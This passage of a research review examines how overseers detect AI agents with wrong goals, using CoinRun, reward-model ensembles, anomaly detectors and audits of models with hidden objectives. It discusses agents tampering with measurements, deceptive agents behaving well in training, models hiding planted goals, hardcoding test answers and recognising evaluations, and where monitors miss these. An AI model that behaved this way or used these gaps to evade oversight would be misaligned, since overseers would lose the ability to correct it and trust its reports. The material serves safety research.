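Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets while varying the share of ambiguous examples from 10% to 100%. At 10%, ACE with a minimum of 10% did best. With a minimum of 50%, it did best when at least half of the examples were ambiguous and poorly when fewer were. DivDis performed best at 50% and D-BAT at 100%. All these methods seem to need a reasonable guess at how common ambiguity is. The researchers suggest raising the minimum until the loss on held-out data gets noticeably worse, but they chose the cut-off knowing the right answers and call it somewhat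 ad hoc.

ACE was also tested on a problem closer to supervising an AI agent. A language model predicts what several measurements will show after an agent acts. In the trusted examples, the measurements are always accurate, so "the outcome was good" and "the measurements look good" fit the data equally well. In the untrusted examples, the agent may have tampered with the measurements to hide a bad outcome. ACE had to separate real successes from fake ones without using any measurements from the untrusted examples.

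On one of the two datasets, it scored within one percentage point of the best method, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. On the other, it clearly beat the baselines but not the best method, which looks for signs of tampering across the individual measurements and scored 96.1%. The language models were small (350 million and 1 billion parameters). Still, it usefully separated two candidates that had been indistinguishable in the trusted data, and did so in text instead of pictures.

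### What the designers have to supply

These methods replace labels with other requirements. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that DivDis and D-BAT both depend heavily on the unlabelled data and the choice of network. They isolated the methods' first stage by assuming that someone would always pick the best head.

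Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the mix of matched and mismatched examples differed from the one that suited the method. With no mismatched examples, both methods performed at chance. Similarly, in CoinRun, even a million unlabelled levels would not lead the heads to disagree in a useful way if the coin were always at the end.

This requirement is easier to meet because designers can collect unlabelled situations without knowing which ones are distinguishing, for example by recording whatever the agent meets in a trial run. But rare situations would probably be missing. If one deployment level in 10,000 has a misplaced coin, a sample of 1,000 levels has less than a 10% chance of including such a level. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to diversify models without a separate unlabelled dataset.

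The choice of network mattered almost as much. On standard image datasets, switching from the best combination of architecture and pretraining to the second-best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. A network's performance on ImageNet, a common image benchmark, poorly predicted which combination would do best. The right choice also depended on the unlabelled data. In one D-BAT experiment, a simple network scored 89.2% and a more sophisticated one 56.7%. When Benoit and colleagues changed only the unlabelled images, the simple network fell to 55.4% and the other rose to 77.0%.

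Going from two models to five did not meaningfully improve results, and DivDis got worse with much larger numbers, such as 64 heads.

A flexible network can fit the training data and still label new examples in any way. For 100 new yes-or-no examples, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sets of answers. Benoit and colleagues prove that 199 functions could all fit the training data and differ from one another on at least half of the 100 examples, without any of them exceeding 50% accuracy. Two heads are sometimes enough in practice because the architecture and pretraining already favour features that people find meaningful.

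Detection is easier than what they measured, because an alarm needs only a model that disagrees, even if that model is wrong. A CoinRun model that had learned some third goal might still disagree with "go right" when the coin moves. But counting any disagreement also makes false alarms very easy to produce. A policy that stands still whenever it meets a background colour missing from training fits all the training levels perfectly. If designers let every such policy trigger an alarm, the agent would ask for help in every new level. Shah and colleagues warned of this excessive caution, and Daniels and colleagues report a milder form of it, in which heads disagree based on irrelevant features.

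Designers therefore have to restrict the candidates to plausible ones, much as they have to choose a prior when computing an explicit posterior over rewards. But this restriction comes mostly from pretraining, which makes it harder to inspect than an explicit prior.

A shared backbone also restricts the heads, which can use only the features it passes on. Training adjusts the backbone along with the heads, so the disagreement penalty can lead the backbone to represent a second feature, but this did not always work. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, each input contained four small pictures, any one of which predicted the label in training. DivDis with four heads recovered the easiest feature with 99.4% accuracy but the hardest with only 53.4%, barely above chance. An earlier method with 16 separate networks reached 58.4% on the hardest, and a network trained directly on that feature reached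 68.7%. When the earlier method's networks shared weights, they learned little beyond the easiest feature. Separate networks may justify the extra computation when the intended goal depends on something hard to learn, although DivDis did better than the earlier method on larger images.

*DIVERSE* produces separate models with less computation. Instead of retraining, it searches for modified versions of one trained network that match its accuracy but make different predictions. It was tested on small image datasets. Scaling these ideas to language is harder. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that one method for learning more diverse features failed on larger image networks, where a related method worked well, and that language modelling was too difficult a task for the assumptions behind either method to hold.

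### Ensembles of reward models

In language-model training, researchers have mostly used ensembles of reward models to protect against bad rewards. A reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they will prefer, and the language model is then trained to score highly on it. Many reward models can fit the same comparisons but score unusual answers differently. If the language model finds answers that one reward model overrates, the others may not overrate them.

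The early results were mixed. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) summarises two of the main studies, by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues. Ensembles often reduced this exploitation, and they worked better when their members already differed before training on the human comparisons. But Eisenstein and colleagues also found mistakes that every member shared, which the language model could still exploit. An earlier study by Gleave and Irving is more discouraging for detection, because an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors. Using that uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random.

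*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging several reward models, for example from different training runs, reduces reward hacking at a definite rate as the ensemble grows. If the average is close to the true reward, a model that improves on the average will also improve on the true reward. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes an earlier comparison of ensemble designs, which found that giving each member its own small set of extra weights throughout the network protects better against reward hacking than giving each only its own final layer.

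However, averaging can remove only the errors that vary between members. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems, rewarding answers that were judged correct by a panel of the model itself and three others from different developers. True accuracy improved at first but declined with further training, while the panel's reward kept rising. The panel behaved more smoothly than a single judge but still failed in the same way.

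Afrin and Shihab show why disagreement may give no warning of such a failure. Suppose each judge's error on an answer is the sum of a part c that all the judges share and a part uⱼ that belongs to judge j alone. With J judges whose individual parts are independent and vary equally:

error variance of the average = Var(c) + Var(u)/J
expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

Error that the judges share adds to the error of their average but not to their disagreement. If four judges each have an error variance of 4, and 3 of that is shared, their average has an error variance of 3.25 and their disagreement is 0.75. If none is shared, the average has an error variance of 1 and the disagreement is 3, so the panel that disagrees less is the less reliable of the two.

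They also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal the error that all the judges share. If every judge gives an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and every judge is overrating it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the panel. Similarly, if five CoinRun agents all move right, their agreement fits a correct goal and a shared mistake equally well.

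The degree of sharing determines how many independent opinions a panel is worth. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the effective number of judges is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In Afrin and Shihab's test with real models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8. The estimate is rough because they measured errors against another model's scores, and that model's mistakes look like errors that all the judges share. In a separate test on mathematics problems with known answers, a panel of five judges picked slightly better answers on average than single judges and overrated its choices less. Ensembles therefore seem worth using to improve the reward, even when their agreement is weak evidence that the reward is right.

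### Errors that grow more alike

Using models from different companies does not necessarily prevent shared mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models was worth only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. An agent that asked for help only when the models disagreed would not have asked on any item where all nine gave the same wrong answer.

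The overlap may be growing as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA that corrects for the fact that two accurate models will agree often anyway:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of two-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A similarity of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option and whether two wrong models chose the same wrong answer.

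Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 language models on two broad sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, a trend they describe as a strong correlation, and it did so within individual subjects too. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and using a different network architecture did not appear to be enough to avoid it.

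A related problem arises when one model grades another. In a study of nine judge models, judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves (an average correlation of 0.84). Some of this reflects better models being more similar to the judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained for every judge after controlling for accuracy.

These results weaken the case for treating agreement among capable models as a sign of safety, though the models tested are now well behind the best. Some of the shared errors may also be correct answers that faulty answer keys marked wrong. More importantly, the questions tested knowledge and reasoning, and two models can make the same factual mistakes while pursuing different goals. The results therefore don't show whether models from different developers tend to learn the same proxy goals, though similar training data and feedback could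 lead them to.

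## The case for detectors run by the overseer

A CoinRun agent that has learned to go right will not ask about a misplaced coin, and several such agents will not disagree about it. Yet anyone who looks through the training levels can see that the coin is always at the right-hand end. This suggests that an agent's overseers should estimate for themselves whether its goal is wrong. They can read the agent's internal activity, predict its goal from its training record, or search for situations where a proxy goal would do badly. Only the first method requires access to the agent's network.

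### Flagging unusual internal reasons

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns an input into an output. Mechanistic anomaly detection uses these activations to flag outputs that the network produced for an unusual internal reason, even if the input and output both look ordinary. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center proposed the idea in a 2022 post, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

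In ARC's main example, a model predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. In every trusted example, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the predicted picture stays the same, but the computation behind it should change. ARC hopes that detecting such changes would also expose an agent that behaves well in training only to survive it. During training, such an agent's answers vary with its beliefs, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. When it later decides to deceive, a detector might flag that something new is driving its answers.

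The proposal needs a precise definition of a "reason", which ARC did not yet have. EleutherAI, an AI research group, tested simpler detectors that look for statistical outliers among activations. It trained "quirky" language models that answered questions correctly when the prompt named a character such as Alice, but followed an unreliable rule when it named one such as Bob. In the first version, a detector could succeed by recognising the two names, so the researchers gave each role a range of names and tested the detector on names it had not seen. They trained the detector only on easy questions answered in Alice's way, then tested whether it could detect when the model answered hard questions in Bob's way.

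One of the simplest detectors measures how far the activations h are from their usual values:

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the average of the activations on trusted questions and Σ describes how they normally vary. If one activation has a standard deviation of 2 and another of 0.1, a shift of 1 is only half a standard deviation for the first but ten standard deviations for the second.

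EleutherAI scored each detector by the probability that it rates a random Bob-style answer as more anomalous than a random Alice-style one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the model Mistral 7B, the best detector that used only trusted examples averaged 0.87. One that could also examine the unlabelled test questions as a batch averaged 0.94, but an overseer who wants to stop the very first mistake has no batch to examine. If the scores for normal and anomalous answers follow bell curves of the same width, and overseers tolerate false alarms on 5% of normal answers, the first detector would catch about 48% of the anomalous answers and the second about 70%.

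Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, extended the tests to the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. The best score that any detector achieved varied greatly by topic:

| Topic | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Populations of cities | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.96 | 0.56 |
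| Hemispheres of cities | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of names differently for hemispheres, sentence implication or science questions, so there was little to detect, which explains some of its low scores. But it had learned to do so for populations, and the detectors still did barely better than chance. For the science questions, another problem was that almost all the easy ones had the answer "true" and almost all the hard ones "false". This change in answers was irrelevant to Alice and Bob but may have obscured the signal.

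The detectors also tended to succeed and fail together. Two that scored activations in different ways had a correlation of 0.97. None worked well unless the activations for the two kinds of names formed reasonably separate clusters. Adding more detectors of this type is therefore unlikely to help when the network does not separate the two kinds of names.

More encouragingly, the best batch detector on Mistral scored 0.96 on questions where Alice and Bob would answer differently and 0.93 where they would give the same answer. It could therefore recognise the unreliable way of answering even when the reliable way would have produced the same answer.

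However, the quirky models had two ways of answering, and the trusted examples contained only the good one. A CoinRun agent that has learned to go right may have just one way of playing. If the overseers treat its training levels as trusted, the goal of going right is the normal reason for its behaviour, and it remains the reason when the agent runs past the coin. An outlier detector, which researchers have tested on CoinRun agents' activations, might react to the coin's unfamiliar position, but it would be detecting novelty rather than a change of goal.

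ARC's more ambitious version might handle this case. A full explanation of why the agent gets the coin in training would mention that the coin is at the end of the level, and this part of the explanation would fail when the coin moves. EleutherAI's detectors contain no such explanation. It is also difficult to choose how much detail to include. A new background colour might set off the alarm if the normal reason is defined narrowly, but under a broad definition a deceptive agent always acts for the normal reason, because it was pursuing its own goal in training too.

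### Audits of models with planted objectives

Overseers can examine a finished model for a wrong goal instead of waiting for an unusual output. Researchers test such audits by planting an objective in a model and training it not to reveal it, so that the investigator can't rely on the model's own report.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, such as always deferring to users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models to keep their behaviour secret, using a weaker method for half of them and a stronger one for the rest. Another language model, acting as investigator, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any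 guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, audits succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the audited model. It used another model to write varied passages for the audited model to continue, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker secrecy training. With the stronger secrecy training, these tools made audits slightly worse. Audits succeeded least often, 22.2% of the time on average, on models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training.

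The investigator sometimes had the relevant evidence but did not use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. A tool that breaks activations into interpretable features found some related to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding.

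Better tools can improve these results quickly. One of the original tools pushed a model's activations towards honesty, but it made audits worse because models often admitted to faults they did not have. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaced it with a tool that found the direction for honesty from new data and applied it differently. On the models trained on documents, audits succeeded about 83% to 91% of the time with the new tool and 42% to 44% without steering. The paper reports no results for the harder models trained on conversations.

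Comparing a model with others can also expose a planted objective. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) uses features from a panel of reference models to reconstruct the audited model's activations, and examines what is left over. The method was tested on three objectives planted in each of two models, including promoting an invented dessert brand. Features in the remainder were 5 to 22 times as active when the objective was at work as in control cases, and suppressing them eliminated the planted behaviour. By design, none of the reference models had the planted objective. The method would probably miss a proxy goal that they had all learned too, because the proxy would be among the shared features and leave nothing in the remainder, just as an ensemble can miss a mistake that all its members make.

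Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns a language model's activations into text. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that the reconstructions capture 60% to 80% of the variation in activations. The training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true. They usually get the general theme right but sometimes contain invented details.

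Anthropic tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the training data, an automated auditor found the motivation 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools. Those other tools had worked in earlier tests by helping the auditor trace the habits to the training data that caused them.

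These audits show that overseers can sometimes find a goal that a model will not report. But a planted goal may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that short, targeted training changes a small, readable part of a network, whereas a goal that emerged gradually might be spread more widely. They also counted an audit as successful if any one of ten guesses was right, so their results don't show how often an investigator would wrongly flag a sound model.

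Designers could also make the policy readable from the start. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trains policies as decision trees, which are sequences of simple if-then tests, and includes detecting goal misgeneralization as a case study. If a CoinRun policy were a tree that never tested the coin's position, an overseer could spot the problem by reading the tree. But Marton notes that tree-based models struggle with images, so the designers would probably have to know that the coin's position mattered and supply it as a separate input.

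### Predicting the goal from the training history

An agent can't change the record of how it was trained. Brown and Young use that record to predict what an agent will prefer in situations it has never met. Their 108 maze agents had each trained on one object or on two in succession. They modelled each agent's choices between 276 pairs of objects by giving every object A a score s(A) and assuming that

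P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

These scores predicted the agents' held-out choices with 89.73% accuracy. A few numbers can summarise preferences this coherent, which makes it realistic to predict them.

Three patterns linked the preferences to training. An agent trained on a red cross and then on a black ring still valued red and crosses. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more. It also learned to value the second object's new feature less than it would have if the objects had no feature in common.

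To explain these patterns, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. Instead of simulating a network with 4.8 million parameters, it simulates how ten numbers change during training, one for each colour and shape:

1. Describe each object by a list φ of its features, and store the agent's current values for the features in a list w.
2. Calculate the object's overall value, v = φ · Sw. The table S records how quickly agents learn to value each feature and how much they confuse features with one another.
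3. Convert v into the probability that the agent reaches the object instead of running out of time, p = e^v / (1 + e^v).
4. Simulate the first stage of training by repeatedly adjusting w in the direction that increases p + τh(p). Here h(p) is the entropy of the outcome, and a larger τ represents less thorough training.
5. Start the next stage from the values that the previous one produced.
6. Use the final values to predict the agent's choices between new pairs of objects.

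Brown and Young fit S, τ and the starting value, 57 numbers in total, to the observed choices of many agents. If a training stage runs to completion, its target object ends with a value of 1/τ.

A simplified example shows how the method reproduces the three patterns. Suppose 1/τ is 4, agents learn all features equally quickly, and every feature starts at 0. Training on a red cross raises red and cross to 2 each, for a total of 4. If the next target is a black cross, it starts at 2 because of cross and has to gain another 2, so black rises to 1 and cross to 3, while red stays at 2. If the agent had trained only on the black cross, black would have reached 2. The method therefore predicts that an agent whose latest target was black will still prefer a red ring to a black one, about 73% of the time when it chooses either.

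Brown and Young tested the method on 298 agents, including some trained with irrelevant objects in the maze. It predicted their choices better than simpler versions, such as one that considered only the last stage of training. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the choices of agents with two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to matter less than which objects appeared in training.

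In CoinRun, the method could warn overseers before the agent encountered a misplaced coin. The coin and the end of the level always appeared together in training, so training would raise the value of both. Suppose the overseers knew from similar agents that S is 2 for the end of the level and 1 for the coin. A feature's share of the total value is proportional to S², so with 1/τ still at 4, the end would be worth 3.2 and the coin 0.8. The predicted chance of the agent choosing the end over the coin would be 92%, regardless of how confident the agent was.

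The method can give this warning only if the overseers list "end of the level" as a feature. If they listed only the coin, the method would give all the value to the coin and predict no problem. They also could not estimate S without having seen similar agents choose between the two features. The possible goals of a language model are much harder to list than the objects in the mazes, which were all simple combinations of a known colour and a known shape. Brown and Young also used only one type of network, one training algorithm and one random seed per agent, so the fitted numbers may not apply to other systems.

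### Searching for distinguishing situations

Overseers may be able to find a distinguishing situation without first listing the possible goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose searching for levels in which the agent does much worse than it could. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is

G(π; θ) = best possible score in θ − score of π in θ

Ordinary training maximises the average score, whereas training for minimax expected regret minimises the worst-case regret. A program called the adversary searches for levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on them.

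When only one level in a hundred is distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy loses very little on average. But an adversary that finds those levels can present only those, and if the policy scores 0 on them when it could have scored 1, its regret is 1.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this form of training rules out goal misgeneralization under ideal conditions. The reasoning is short:

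- The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is best in every level and has no regret anywhere.
- The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero. If training ends within ε of that optimum, the agent's expected regret is at most ε in every level.
- Deployment draws on the same set of levels, so the agent's average score there is within ε of the best possible, no matter how common distinguishing levels become.

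The proof works for any proxy goal, including one that nobody has thought of. The guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the adversary is from perfect.

The tests of this idea used three grid worlds where a mouse moves through a maze. In the first, the mouse should find cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and an agent trained where keys are scarce may keep collecting more than it needs when keys are plentiful. The share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

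Ordinary training on random levels led to goal misgeneralization in the corner and key worlds until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish world, 1% was enough to prevent it. Training with the adversaries prevented it at 1% in the corner world, and some adversaries needed less. The strongest adversary could edit levels as well as replay them, and it was given the exact value of the best possible score for each level. It made training robust in all three worlds at every share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

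The exact best score is usually unavailable, so the more realistic adversaries estimated regret using the highest score the agent had ever achieved in the level. This can hide the problem the adversaries are meant to find. If the best possible score is 3 but the agent's highest score is 1, and it scores 1 again, its estimated regret is 0 when its true regret is 2. This happened in the key world, where the agent was unlikely to get a high score by chance because there were few chests. The editing adversary, using these estimates, did worse there than training on random levels.

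The method assumes that distinguishing levels are available during training and that the reward is correct in them. Both assumptions hold in CoinRun if the simulator can move the coin. But if every available level has the coin at the end, the adversary cannot find a distinguishing level. When the grid-world training levels included no distinguishing ones, the editing adversary could prevent misgeneralization only if its edits could create them.

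The reward assumption is demanding too, because designers are most likely to overlook unusual situations. In the Lavaland experiments, the designers' reward gave no useful information about lava, so an adversary that relied on it would not have treated driving through lava as a failure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that future methods treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels.

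The method is meant to prevent wrong goals, but overseers could also use it to detect them by looking at the levels with the highest regret. They would still have to check each level, because an agent that gets stuck also has high regret. A mouse that walks efficiently past the cheese to the corner probably has the wrong goal, while one that keeps bumping into a wall more likely lacks skill.

An overseer can search for regret without reading the agent's network, but the search depends on the agent behaving in the simulator as it would elsewhere. That assumption is safe for the maze agents but less safe for language models. Anthropic reports that on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, its text descriptions showed signs that Claude recognised it was being evaluated, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. If an agent pursued the intended goal whenever it recognised a simulation,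 its regret there would be low and the adversary would find nothing wrong. The theorem would not rule out a wrong goal in deployment, because the levels the adversary could choose would not include the real situations.

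## Does the agent's network contain the warning? Evidence from CoinRun

Overseers would have less searching to do if an agent's own network reacted to a misplaced coin. The agent might become less sure of its next action, or the activations behind that action might look unusual. Trinh and colleagues tested both possibilities, so their experiment is the most direct evidence on whether an agent with the wrong goal can itself signal that something is wrong.

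The researchers trained two agents with PPO. The weak agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels and learned to go right. The expert agent trained on levels with the coin in random places and stood in for a human mentor. They then ran the weak agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever a signal crossed a set threshold, the expert chose the action for that one step, and then the weak agent resumed control. A run earned 10 if the agent got the coin and 0 otherwise.

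The researchers did not penalize the agent for asking for help, because the value of a supervisor's time differs so much between applications. They recorded the ask-for-help percentage, the share of steps on which the agent asked, and compared signals at equal percentages. Otherwise the signal that triggered the most requests would usually look best, since an agent that asks at every step performs as well as the expert.

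### Confidence in the next action

Five of the signals came from the weak agent's action output. The network gives each action a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits z into probabilities:

p(a) = e^z(a) / Σ_b e^z(b)

The agent then draws its action at random from these probabilities. Four of the signals each triggered a request when a different number was too low: the highest probability, the highest logit, the probability of the action drawn, or the logit of the action drawn. The fifth triggered a request when the entropy was too high. Logits can carry information that probabilities lose, since adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

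The researchers set the thresholds using ordinary levels. For example, they found the value that the highest probability fell below on 20% of steps in those levels. When the agent used that value as its threshold for asking in the test levels, it asked on almost exactly 20% of steps. The match was equally close at other thresholds, so moving the coin hardly changed the agent's overall confidence. The objection predicts this for a competent agent with the wrong goal, although a brief loss of confidence near the coin might not show up in the overall rate.

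There was no such dip at the coin. The agent rarely asked for help when it met a coin in the middle of a level, and asked most often at the far right wall, after passing the coin. All five signals still led to more coins than no help, even when the agent asked very rarely. None was significantly better than the others.

In training, the episode ended as soon as the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so it never had to choose an action at the wall with nothing left to reach. That position is new whether or not the agent registers the missing coin. This is a simpler explanation than the one Trinh and colleagues suggest, which is that the agent may realise at the wall that there is no coin and that the level is not ending as expected. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent's critic valued the end of the level just as highly when no coin was there, so the missing coin does not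 seem to have lowered the reward it predicted.

### Anomalies in the picture and in the activations

Because the coin appears on screen before the agent passes it, the researchers next looked for anomalies in what the agent saw. They used Deep-SVDD, a method that trains a network f to map familiar inputs close to a central point c. The anomaly score of a new input x is its distance from that point:

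score(x) = ‖f(x) − c‖

They trained one detector on images from ordinary levels and another on the weak agent's activations in response to those images. The activations came from the penultimate layer, just before the action output. The activation detector clearly outperformed the five confidence signals, but the image detector barely did, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters.

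Then they tried asking at random, with the same fixed probability at every step. This beat all five confidence signals by a wide margin and did about as well as the anomaly detectors. The activation detector's requests were spread throughout the level, with no apparent connection to the coin, so the detector may have beaten the confidence signals because it asked earlier, as random asking does.

A rough calculation shows why random asking is so hard to beat. Suppose the agent takes ten steps to pass a coin, and an expert action on any one of them would collect it. An agent that asks on a random 10% of steps has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of asking at least once during those ten steps. An agent that asks only at the wall will never ask during them, even if it asks equally often overall.

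The experiment therefore supports the claim that help from a mentor reduces the harm from a wrong goal. It gives no evidence that the agent's confidence or activations helped it choose the right moment to ask for help.

### Detectors trained on the test levels

To find out how much better a good signal could do, Trinh and colleagues used PPO to train two more policies, which they call skylines, on levels with misplaced coins. At each step, a skyline decides whether the weak agent or the expert acts, with the goal of getting the coin. Skylines aren't a practical safeguard, because training them requires access to the situations the agent is supposed to be unprepared for. One skyline saw the game image, and the other saw only the weak agent's penultimate-layer activations.

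Both skylines did far better than any of the signals, and even better than the expert playing alone, but they asked in different situations:

| What the skyline saw | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Weak agent's activations | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The skyline with image input consistently requested help when a coin appeared in the middle of a level, and never without one. The image therefore contains enough information for a good alarm. Armstrong and colleagues' ACE, which recovered the coin as a possible goal, also used game frames rather than an agent's activations.

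The skyline that took activations as input tended to ask for help near ledges, where the agent has to decide whether to jump, how high and how far. Many of the misplaced coins were on ledges, so the expert's help there often led the agent to the coin. A policy could learn to ask near ledges from reward alone, even if it had no information about coins.

Trinh and colleagues infer that the weak agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. They think PPO failed to capture a part of the world that made no immediate difference to reward. If so, any method that gives an already trained agent a rule for asking, without examples of when it should ask, has a fundamental limit. This would strengthen the original objection, because no choice of threshold can recover information that the network does not contain.

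### Is the coin missing from the network?

The skylines are indirect evidence for that conclusion. The activation skyline's requests were about twice as frequent without the coin as with it, so they were not statistically independent of the coin. Ledges may explain the difference, and a fair test would compare the same ledge with and without a coin on it. The skyline was also trained for reward, so once it had learned a rule about ledges that increased its reward, further training may have done little to make it extract anything subtler. Training a separate classifier to read the coin's position from the activations would be a more direct test.

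The behaviour of similar agents suggests that the network carries at least a little information about the coin. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, which is hard to explain if no information about the coin reached the part that chooses actions. The evidence from the agent's critic, which shares the convolutional layers that process the image with the action output, is mixed. In a comparison of 950 images from different stages of levels, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate. But when the researchers mapped which pixels affected that estimate, the end wall stood out consistently and the coin occasionally.

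The best evidence that the warning is not completely absent comes from *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). The paper examines a PPO agent trained on the original version of CoinRun, which differs slightly from the later one but also always put the coin at the end of the level during training. The researchers looked for combinations of activations that respond to particular objects. In the third of the network's five convolutional layers, they found one for coins, as well as others for walls, buzzsaws and enemies. In one frame, the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin, and the agent's estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98%.

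The shape was next to a wall, as every coin in training had been. One frame can't show whether the wall mattered, but it fits a weaker version of the missing-coin hypothesis, in which the network recognises coins mainly in their usual surroundings. Members of the team behind the misplaced-coin experiments later repeated this kind of analysis on levels with moved coins. Coins appeared in several features, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and no feature clearly picked out coins wherever they were. The team members considered the results inconclusive. They also ran Hilton and colleagues' agent on their modified levels, and it ignored the coin and went to the end, as their own agent had.

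The CoinRun agent's network had a feature for coins, yet the agent still pursued the end of the level. Representing the coin is therefore not enough for an agent to warn that its goal is ambiguous. Its network would also have to represent that a coin away from the wall is unusual, and that information would have to trigger a request for help.

Hilton and colleagues also give a reason to expect a weak representation. When they trained agents on only 100 levels, the agents completed less than two thirds of new levels, and their features focused on irrelevant background objects. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed about 99%, and most of their features made sense to the researchers. Hilton and colleagues suggest that networks tend to form interpretable features for the things that vary in training, though they call this hypothesis "highly unproven". In CoinRun, the layout varies from level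 to level, but the coin's position relative to the wall never does, so training does little to make a network represent the coin and the wall separately.

The results also depend on which layer researchers examine. Hilton and colleagues found layers other than the third much harder to interpret, and the later ones seemed to mix several objects together. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) gives a clearer example from a maze game in which a mouse looks for cheese. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from one layer's activations whether there was cheese at a particular spot, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without. Probes on the main convolutional outputs scored between 99% and 100% on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses. A probe on the fully connected layer near the end of the network scored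 68%, compared with 67% for always answering "cheese".

If researchers had probed only that late layer, they could have concluded that the agent did not represent the cheese. But a probe on the action logits scored 81%, so some information about the cheese evidently reached the output. The comparison with CoinRun is loose, because this network had a different design and the agent was rewarded for getting the cheese. Finding the coin in an early layer of a CoinRun agent would also prove little, since early layers retain much of the picture whether or not the agent uses it. It would be more useful to measure how far through the network the coin's position can still be decoded, but Trinh and colleagues tested only the penultimate layer.

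They also tested only PPO, and agents trained with another algorithm might retain more information about the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that a good strategy for asking must be tailored to the algorithm that trained the agent.

A larger comparison supports the practical side of Trinh and colleagues' conclusion. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) studied when agents should hand control to an expert in 19 environments, 11 of them from the same collection of games as CoinRun. In 15 of the 19, skylines trained on the raw observations did better than those trained only on the agent's activations or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues suggest that an agent trained only to work alone does not acquire useful information about its uncertainty in an easily extracted form.

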